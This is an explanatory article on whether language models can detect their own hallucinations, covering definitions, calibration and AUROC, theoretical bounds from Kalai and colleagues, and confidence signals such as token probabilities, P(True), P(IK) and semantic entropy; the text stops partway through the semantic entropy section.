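# Can language models know when they are hallucinating?

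## What is a hallucination, and what would count as knowing about it?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false, such as a wrong birthday or a court case that never happened. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. False statements read as well as true ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell them apart by the prose. Whether the model can tell depends partly on how it works and partly on what counts as knowing.

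### How a language model produces an answer

A language model continues text. Its input, the prompt, is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps. When the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

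Given the prompt "The capital of Washington State is", a language model assigns some probability to "Olympia", some to "Seattle" and a little to thousands of other tokens. The word it outputs is a small part of what it computed. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that output "Seattle" while still giving "Olympia" a high probability. On questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first only 17.2% of the time, but had it among its top five 57.9% of the time. This gap overstates what the model knows, because five guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer.

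A language model turns a prompt into next-token probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model computes a list of thousands of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last layer determines the next-token probabilities. Anyone who has the model's files can read these numbers. A common way to find out what information they contain is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property, such as whether the answer is correct, from the hidden states alone.

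What the layers do depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Pretraining runs through a huge corpus of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next word a little more probable. This step doesn't check whether the text is true. The result is an autocomplete system. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of completing "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" when the birthday is absent from the training data. The model can still supply a well-formed date, and there are statistical reasons to expect that it will. Post-training then turns the autocomplete system into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences and rewards.

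After that, the developer freezes the weights, and a conversation does not change them. The model therefore answers questions using only its parametric knowledge, which it can recall from its weights without looking anything up, and the text in the prompt. The prompt includes the question, the conversation so far, any documents a search tool has fetched and any reasoning the model has already written. News from after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training text ends, can reach the model only through the prompt.

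### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai and his co-authors define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", and the word "confident" matters. If a model answers "I'm not sure, perhaps 3 July" and the date is wrong, it has made an error, but the hedge gives the reader a reason to check. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would call that answer a hypothesis and reserve "hallucination" for errors made without a hedge.

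Much of the research uses a looser definition than this. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When a study doesn't separate the two, a detector can score well by flagging answers in which the model has already admitted doubt, which readers could spot without a detector.

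Whether an answer counts as false also depends on the standard used to judge it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct.

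Several different failures fit the definition, and there is no reason to expect them all to look alike from the inside.

Some hallucinations are invented details. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When a model has no information about the answer, its probability is spread over many candidates, which shows up as different answers across repeated runs.

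If thousands of web pages repeat a popular myth, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that has learned its corpus well may instead give the claim a high probability and repeat it on every run. A method that looks for low probability or variation between runs would then miss the error. Post-training has reduced such errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, but presumably only for myths that the trainers recognise as myths.

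A model can also contradict a text in its prompt. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says the revenue exceeded them. A person or a second program can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article, whereas a birthday recalled from the weights can't be checked this way. Any internal trace of the error would probably reflect how the model used the article, not whether it had ever learned the fact.

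Kim and colleagues found some evidence that which signal works depends on the type of error, although they classified errors differently. They rephrased each question up to 30 times and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion", after the finding that people who know the Noah story still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If no version did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Methods that use the model's own words did worst on confabulations. Methods that use internal states caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Each group had only a handful of methods, which varied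 a lot, so the ordering is suggestive at best.

"Confabulation" is an older term in medicine, where it describes patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with false accounts without intending to deceive anyone. Some authors prefer it to "hallucination" because a hallucination is a false perception, and inventing a citation is much more like filling a gap in memory. The word has no settled meaning for models either. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that are arbitrary and change from run to run, whereas Kim and colleagues apply it to errors that persist through every rephrasing. A myth that a model repeats consistently would therefore be a confabulation only in Kim and colleagues' usage.

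### Four senses of knowing

Suppose a model gives a wrong birthday. Someone who claims it "knew" the date was wrong could mean that its probabilities were lower than usual, with no date getting more than a few per cent. They could mean that a probe can detect a difference between its hidden states and those that accompany right answers. They could mean that the model gives a low figure when a user asks how sure it is. Or they could mean that it acts on the doubt, by abstaining (declining to answer) or looking the date up.

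These usually go together in people, so it is easy to confuse them, but a model can have one without another. In the DeepSeek example, the prompt asked the model to answer only if it knew the date. It gave a different date in each of three runs, which suggests that no single date had much probability, but it still answered every time.

Probabilities and hidden states are the hardest pair to separate, because the last hidden state determines the probabilities. A drop in probability therefore always corresponds to something inside the model, but not necessarily to a sign of error. Probability also drops when a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which probes for truthfulness generalised poorly to new material. It is easier to show that hidden states can contain information about correctness that the model's answers don't reflect. *Inside-Out*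 (2025) trained a linear classifier on hidden states to judge candidate answers, and compared its scores with what the model produced over 1,000 attempts at each question. In the extreme cases, the classifier ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model almost never generated it.

Hidden states can also carry a signal that is missing from the model's stated confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models that forecast world events and state a percentage with each forecast. Probes on the hidden states gave percentages much closer to the real success rate than the ones the models stated. Sometimes a model expresses doubt only when invited to. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, confabulations made up 36% of the questions the models got wrong. When the researchers added a prompt containing the line "If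 uncertain, say: I don't know", that share fell to 4%, because on most of those questions the models now admitted uncertainty in response to at least one version of the prompt.

A model can report low confidence in an answer and still give it, even when abstaining would score better on average. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Answering is better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), or about 91% for a penalty of 10. The models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, and it scored −0.69 across penalties of 10 and above, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When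 the researchers counted the model as abstaining whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold, the score rose to almost exactly zero.

Models sometimes act on doubt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with an option to decline and a prompt urging caution. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, and its token probabilities from the first round were the best predictor of which questions it declined. The researchers also altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B directly. The model declined 66.5% of questions when its states were shifted towards the pattern typical of low confidence, and 7.0% when they were shifted in the opposite direction.

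These two results can both hold, because the experiments varied different things. Kumaran's team compared questions under one set of instructions, while Wang's team mostly compared penalties. A model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still fail to decline more of them when the penalty for errors rises. Kumaran's team also found that models abstained more when the prompt stated a threshold ("more than T % confident"). Perhaps models can follow a threshold but do not derive one from a penalty, though this is a guess, since the two studies also used different models and question formats.

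In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence and later decide whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The rating predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A low rating may therefore be more a sign that the model is likely to withdraw its answer than that the answer is likely to be wrong. All four senses also fall short of truth-tracking, which is holding a belief in such a way that one would not hold it if it were false.

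### Calibration and discrimination

Most of the evidence on these questions is reported as one of two numbers, which measure different things. Both are calculated from a confidence score, which can be a token probability, a probe's output or a percentage the model writes down.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

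ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A score of zero is perfect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* that the score depends somewhat on how one draws the bins.

Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

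Imagine a model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and consider four ways it might assign confidence.

| Confidence assigned | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% to every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% to fifty answers (45 right), 50% to the other fifty (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 |
| The same two groups, but 100% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 99% to all 70 right answers, 90% to all 30 wrong ones | 0.28 | 1 |

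The model in the top row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so every comparison between the two is a tie. In the next row, 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them and 850 are ties, so AUROC is (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100, or 0.74. Adding ten points to every confidence score spoils the calibration but doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also stresses this property. The model in the bottom row sounds extremely overconfident, but someone who knew to set the threshold at 95% could remove every error.

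Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. With a few hundred questions whose answers are known, one can rescale a model's confidence scores until they match its success rate. But rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the ranking, which is needed to pick out individual hallucinations. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

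In Kumaran's experiments, token probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Across four models that answered without a separate reasoning step, AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a verbal scale. Yona and colleagues put the general range for realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, whatever the method. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which is higher than any result they found for questions that depend on recalled facts.

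## Why does training on text produce confident falsehoods?

People write many myths and mistakes, and a model trained to predict their text will repeat some of them. Repeated mistakes don't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that a pretrained model would make up details like these even if all its training text were true. They revised the argument for *Nature* in April 2026.

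The argument is about models that predict text well. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus. But both predict text poorly, because people also write many other sentences.

### Generating and classifying

The proof compares producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also judge them, by counting a statement as true whenever its probability is high enough. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that is bad at judging statements in this way must also be bad at producing true ones.

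Take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. Admissions of ignorance count as valid. The training text contains only statements from V. To test the model as a classifier, toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from the same distribution as the training text, and on tails, pick one of the errors, each with equal chance. The model classifies the statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem is then:

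err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures a mismatch between the model and the text. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up those probabilities. Then add up how often the same statements occur in the training distribution. δ is the difference between the two totals.

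If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the 1/(2|E|) probability that the test draws it. Accepted false statements therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose it rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training distribution. This adds 10% to err_iiv, because only half the test comes from that distribution. The total probability the model gives to statements below the threshold must be within δ of 20%. Hardly any of it can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

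### Two hundred missing birthdays

Ignoring leap years, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Suppose people write about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, and always give the right date. A model has learned 800 of these dates but has never seen the other 200. V then contains 1,000 right dates and 1,000 admissions of ignorance, and E contains 364,000 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.0055.

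A good predictor will mention the 200 people about as often as the text does. With no other information, it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each statement about these people then has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects the right dates along with the wrong ones. That makes err_iiv 0.10. The 800 statements above the threshold make up 80% of both the model's output and the text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0055, or about 19.5%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

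The model could also handle the 200 people differently:

| What the model does about the 200 people | Error rate | δ | Lower bound from the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks a date at random | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% |
| Always gives 1 January | 19.9% | 0.2 | none |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.2 | none |

A model that always gives the same date has a δ large enough to cancel the bound, but it is wrong just as often. Always picking the most probable token could produce this behaviour. Abstaining removes the errors but also makes δ large, because "I don't know" makes up a fifth of the model's statements and never appears in the training text.

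The falsehoods sound confident because people who write down a birthday generally state it without hedging, and a model that imitates them will do the same.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody has a list of the facts that a corpus leaves out, but we can estimate how much it leaves out with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one item at random from a sample, the chance that it appears nowhere else in the sample is the share of items that occur exactly once. The next item drawn from the same source should therefore be new about that often.

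Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this Good–Turing estimate to language models. They looked at arbitrary facts, which can't be deduced from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They showed that a model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least the share that appear only once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

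Their model generated text without a prompt and had no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both, and derived a similar bound from the classification argument. With at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ, and is 364 for birthdays. The term with N corrects for sample size and is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. So if 20% of the birthday facts in a large corpus appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

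The errors fall on people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It may well memorise a date it has seen once, and the singletons only indicate how often unseen birthdays will come up. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses at random on the rest. Its error rate is roughly the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much stronger.

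A better training method can't solve this problem. Training can't depend on answers that are missing from the data, so we can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training finished. The trained model then has no better than an even chance of classifying them correctly.

Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound therefore does not imply errors, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from some words and apply to others, which keeps err_iiv low. Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting photos of pets. With enough labelled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it will never learn to identify a pet's birthday from its photo.

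The singleton bound doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors, publishers and libraries list the same book or article in many places, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a lower bound on errors when memory is limited, and under that limit even facts the model saw in training can become unreliable. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also assumes limited memory, and treats the model as a device for distinguishing known facts from other plausible claims.

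### How far the bound depends on its assumptions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed well below the share of facts that appeared only once. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

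They also tried deliberately miscalibrating models. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. With GPT-2, whose design is closer to current chatbots', late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. This fits the birthday table, where a large δ goes with either no errors or as many as before. The models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages probably don't carry over to larger ones.

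Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If the training data is all true, every hallucination is an innovation. They show that innovation nearly always brings hallucination under two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala's framework, that true statements are rare and that the training data does not indicate which unseen statements are true. If at most K statements are true and U is the set of unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. A model that can produce at least one of them therefore has at least a 1 − K/|U| chance of being able to produce a falsehood.

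The rate also has a lower bound. If K/|U| is one in 10,000, then with 99% probability at least 99% of what the model says beyond its training data is false. This holds for any corpus size, whether or not the model is calibrated. Within this framework, the only sure way to avoid falsehoods is to say nothing new. Das and Srivastava also found that the two rates moved together in small models trained on customer reviews. But raters in that experiment judged only whether each output could pass as a review, which has little to do with whether it was true.

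The assumption that the data contains no hints is reasonable for birthdays, but not for much of science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption would make discovery essentially impossible for any learning algorithm, yet language models have contributed to new mathematics, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The researchers assume instead that some unseen statements are plausible candidates with a moderate chance of being true. If each candidate has an even chance, a model should produce about one discovery for every hallucination. They trained models on data about materials and gene regulation, then tested them on results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training sets had more singletons made more correct predictions. A high singleton rate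 therefore suggests that a model will say new things, but how many of them are false depends on the subject.

### Two meanings of calibration

δ compares how often the model generates the statements above the threshold, taken as a group, with how often the same statements occur in the training text. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing. Kalai and Vempala use a stricter measure that makes the comparison at many levels of probability, but it too compares the model with the text. "Calibrated language models must hallucinate" sounds like a paradox because calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy, which would seem to make a model less likely to mislead anyone.

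In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish probabilistic miscalibration, where a model's samples don't match a specified distribution, from semantic miscalibration, where its confidence doesn't reflect correctness.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 40% of the text, but the model gives them a total probability of only 30%. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would improve the model's predictions. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, shows that the initial rate of improvement is exactly δ. Training keeps making such improvements, so a model flexible enough to make this one should end up with δ close to zero.

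In the birthday example, the model that picks dates at random is calibrated in both senses. Its δ is zero, and it gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is how often that date is right. It still hallucinates 364 times out of 365. The model that says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.2, but every date it gives is right, so its confidence can match its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues write that models which do not err "must not be calibrated", by which they mean calibrated in the sense of δ. Such a model has to abstain more often than its training text does, or keep to subjects it knows, but it doesn't have to misjudge its own chances of being right. Horokh and Rizzo work through an exception to the claim. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would make no errors and have a δ of zero, but it would need to have learned every fact that the text could ever mention.

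Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4 as evidence that real models behave this way. OpenAI found that it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That finding compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's graph of the result but note that it doesn't show the kind of calibration they study, so it is only indirect evidence about δ.

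A model trained on text may still be able to detect its own hallucinations. In the random-date model, they would be detectable from their low probabilities. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which models could identify their own hallucinations, and consider these findings consistent with their theorem. They argue that even an ideal model would make things up if its goal were to predict text.

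### Abstaining after pretraining

Because the argument assumes error-free training data, it shows that models can hallucinate even when they haven't been trained on false text. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make the problem worse, but the theorem doesn't measure by how much. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that repeats a popular myth exactly as it appeared in the training data.

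Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem either. The theorem already covers this case because it counts abstentions as valid. A model that imitates text will abstain about as often as the text does, and writers admit ignorance when they don't know something themselves. Someone writing an obituary usually knows the date of birth, so nothing in obituaries marks which dates a model trained on them will fail to learn.

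The argument also applies only to models that still match their training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a language model in that direction by teaching it to abstain when its probabilities are spread across many answers. Kalai and colleagues blame the limited progress so far partly on benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

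## Do a model's output probabilities reveal its errors?

Teaching a model to abstain when its probabilities are spread across many answers helps only if it gets those questions wrong, which it often does. But a model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than claims, so researchers first have to turn them into a confidence score for a whole answer. They have used the probability of the answer's words, the probability the model assigns to "true" when shown its own answer, a trained prediction of whether the model will get the question right, and the agreement among repeated answers.

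### The probability of the words

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer can score low even when each token has a high probability. If each token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer scores 59% and a twenty-token answer scores 12%. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which puts long and short answers on the same scale.

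*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares this average with a predictor trained to recognise easy and hard questions. The trained predictor failed on a new set of questions because it had learned what easy questions look like in the old set. The average still worked on the new set because it depends on how the model answers rather than on the type of question. Its performance varied across the three model families tested.

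Averaging doesn't account for the different ways a model can word the same answer. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but words this as "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. No single wording has a probability above 40%, even though all three are correct.

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

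### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was the founding study of these signals. It tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion weights, mostly without post-training, and began with multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and several other sets. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and asked for a letter. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option, and better when the prompt included a few solved examples.

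A model can do well on this test just by comparing the listed options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help.

The researchers therefore tried judging one answer at a time. They had the model answer a question, showed it the question again with its proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is called P(True). The reply is again a single letter, so the wording of the original answer doesn't matter.

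Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, since this gives it some information about how much its answers vary. The benefit was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

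Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones, presumably because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. A model's own mistakes are harder for it to catch because they were plausible enough for it to write.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and his co-authors also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output for the estimate and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

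The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's estimates separated questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The four training tasks in the last column were trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. The school maths problems were new to the model in both cases.

| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
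| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model trained only on trivia was often poorly calibrated on the other tasks, and mostly underconfident. On LAMBADA it gave low estimates to nearly everything.

P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information in the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its estimated chance of knowing the answer was 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the P(IK) training had not included any source documents.

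A model could learn to predict P(IK) just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only A got right, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model's estimates therefore contained some information specific to that model, but the differences were small, so much of what P(IK) measures may be general difficulty.

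### How post-training changes the probabilities

People mostly use post-trained models, whose probabilities are less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Yet the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so post-training seems to have changed its confidence much more than its knowledge.

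More recent models also become less well calibrated after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, the average calibration error was 0.06 for the pretrained versions and 0.19 for the post-trained ones with the same plain prompt. It rose to 0.22 with the chat format that post-trained models normally use. Most of the increase therefore came from the training rather than the format. Accuracy improved from 68% to 73% over the same steps. Calibration error rose much more in some models than in others, from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B but from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

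The chat format matters more for P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the calibration error by about 0.10, so part of the overconfidence is easy to remove.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature setting, 2.5, largely fixed calibration on three different tests for an earlier generation of post-trained models. Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities more even. At 2.5, a 99% probability for one of two options becomes 86%. They warned, however, that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

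Post-training may make a model's output probabilities less useful for detecting errors. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated OpenAI's comparison on models from five developers. Many post-trained models gave nearly all their probability to one option on almost every question, whether or not they were right. The researchers point out that rescaling can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same score. However, token probabilities often still rank right answers above wrong ones to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 in Kumaran's experiments.

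Among models that reason before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their final probabilities were as extreme as those of ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options at length, and their probabilities stayed spread out and fairly well calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that different training methods explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

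### Recent models, before and after answering

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before attempting a problem, each model estimated its chance of solving it. After answering, it estimated the chance that its answer was right. These estimates resemble P(IK) and P(True), but Kale took them from percentages the models wrote, not from token probabilities, because outsiders could use the models only through their developers' interfaces.

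| AUROC | GPT-5.4 before | GPT-5.4 after | Claude Sonnet 4.6 before | Claude Sonnet 4.6 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Only Claude's improvement in mathematics is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Working through a math problem can reveal difficulties that aren't visible in the question. Recalling a trivia answer gives a model much less to check, which may be why answering first made little difference there.

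Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, and stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated. Calibration was substantially worse on 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local news and public information, so the language itself was apparently not the main problem. Such facts probably appear rarely in training text, which means stated confidence was least reliable on the kind of question where the Good–Turing argument predicts many made-up answers.

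### Semantic entropy

Instead of scoring one answer, one can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version of this idea. It groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. The method has four steps:

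1. Sample several answers to the question, with the model choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other, given the question. If they do, they go in the same group. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group, then rescale so that the groups add up to 1. If the token probabilities aren't available, use the share of the answers that fall in each group.
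4. Calculate the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum covers all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

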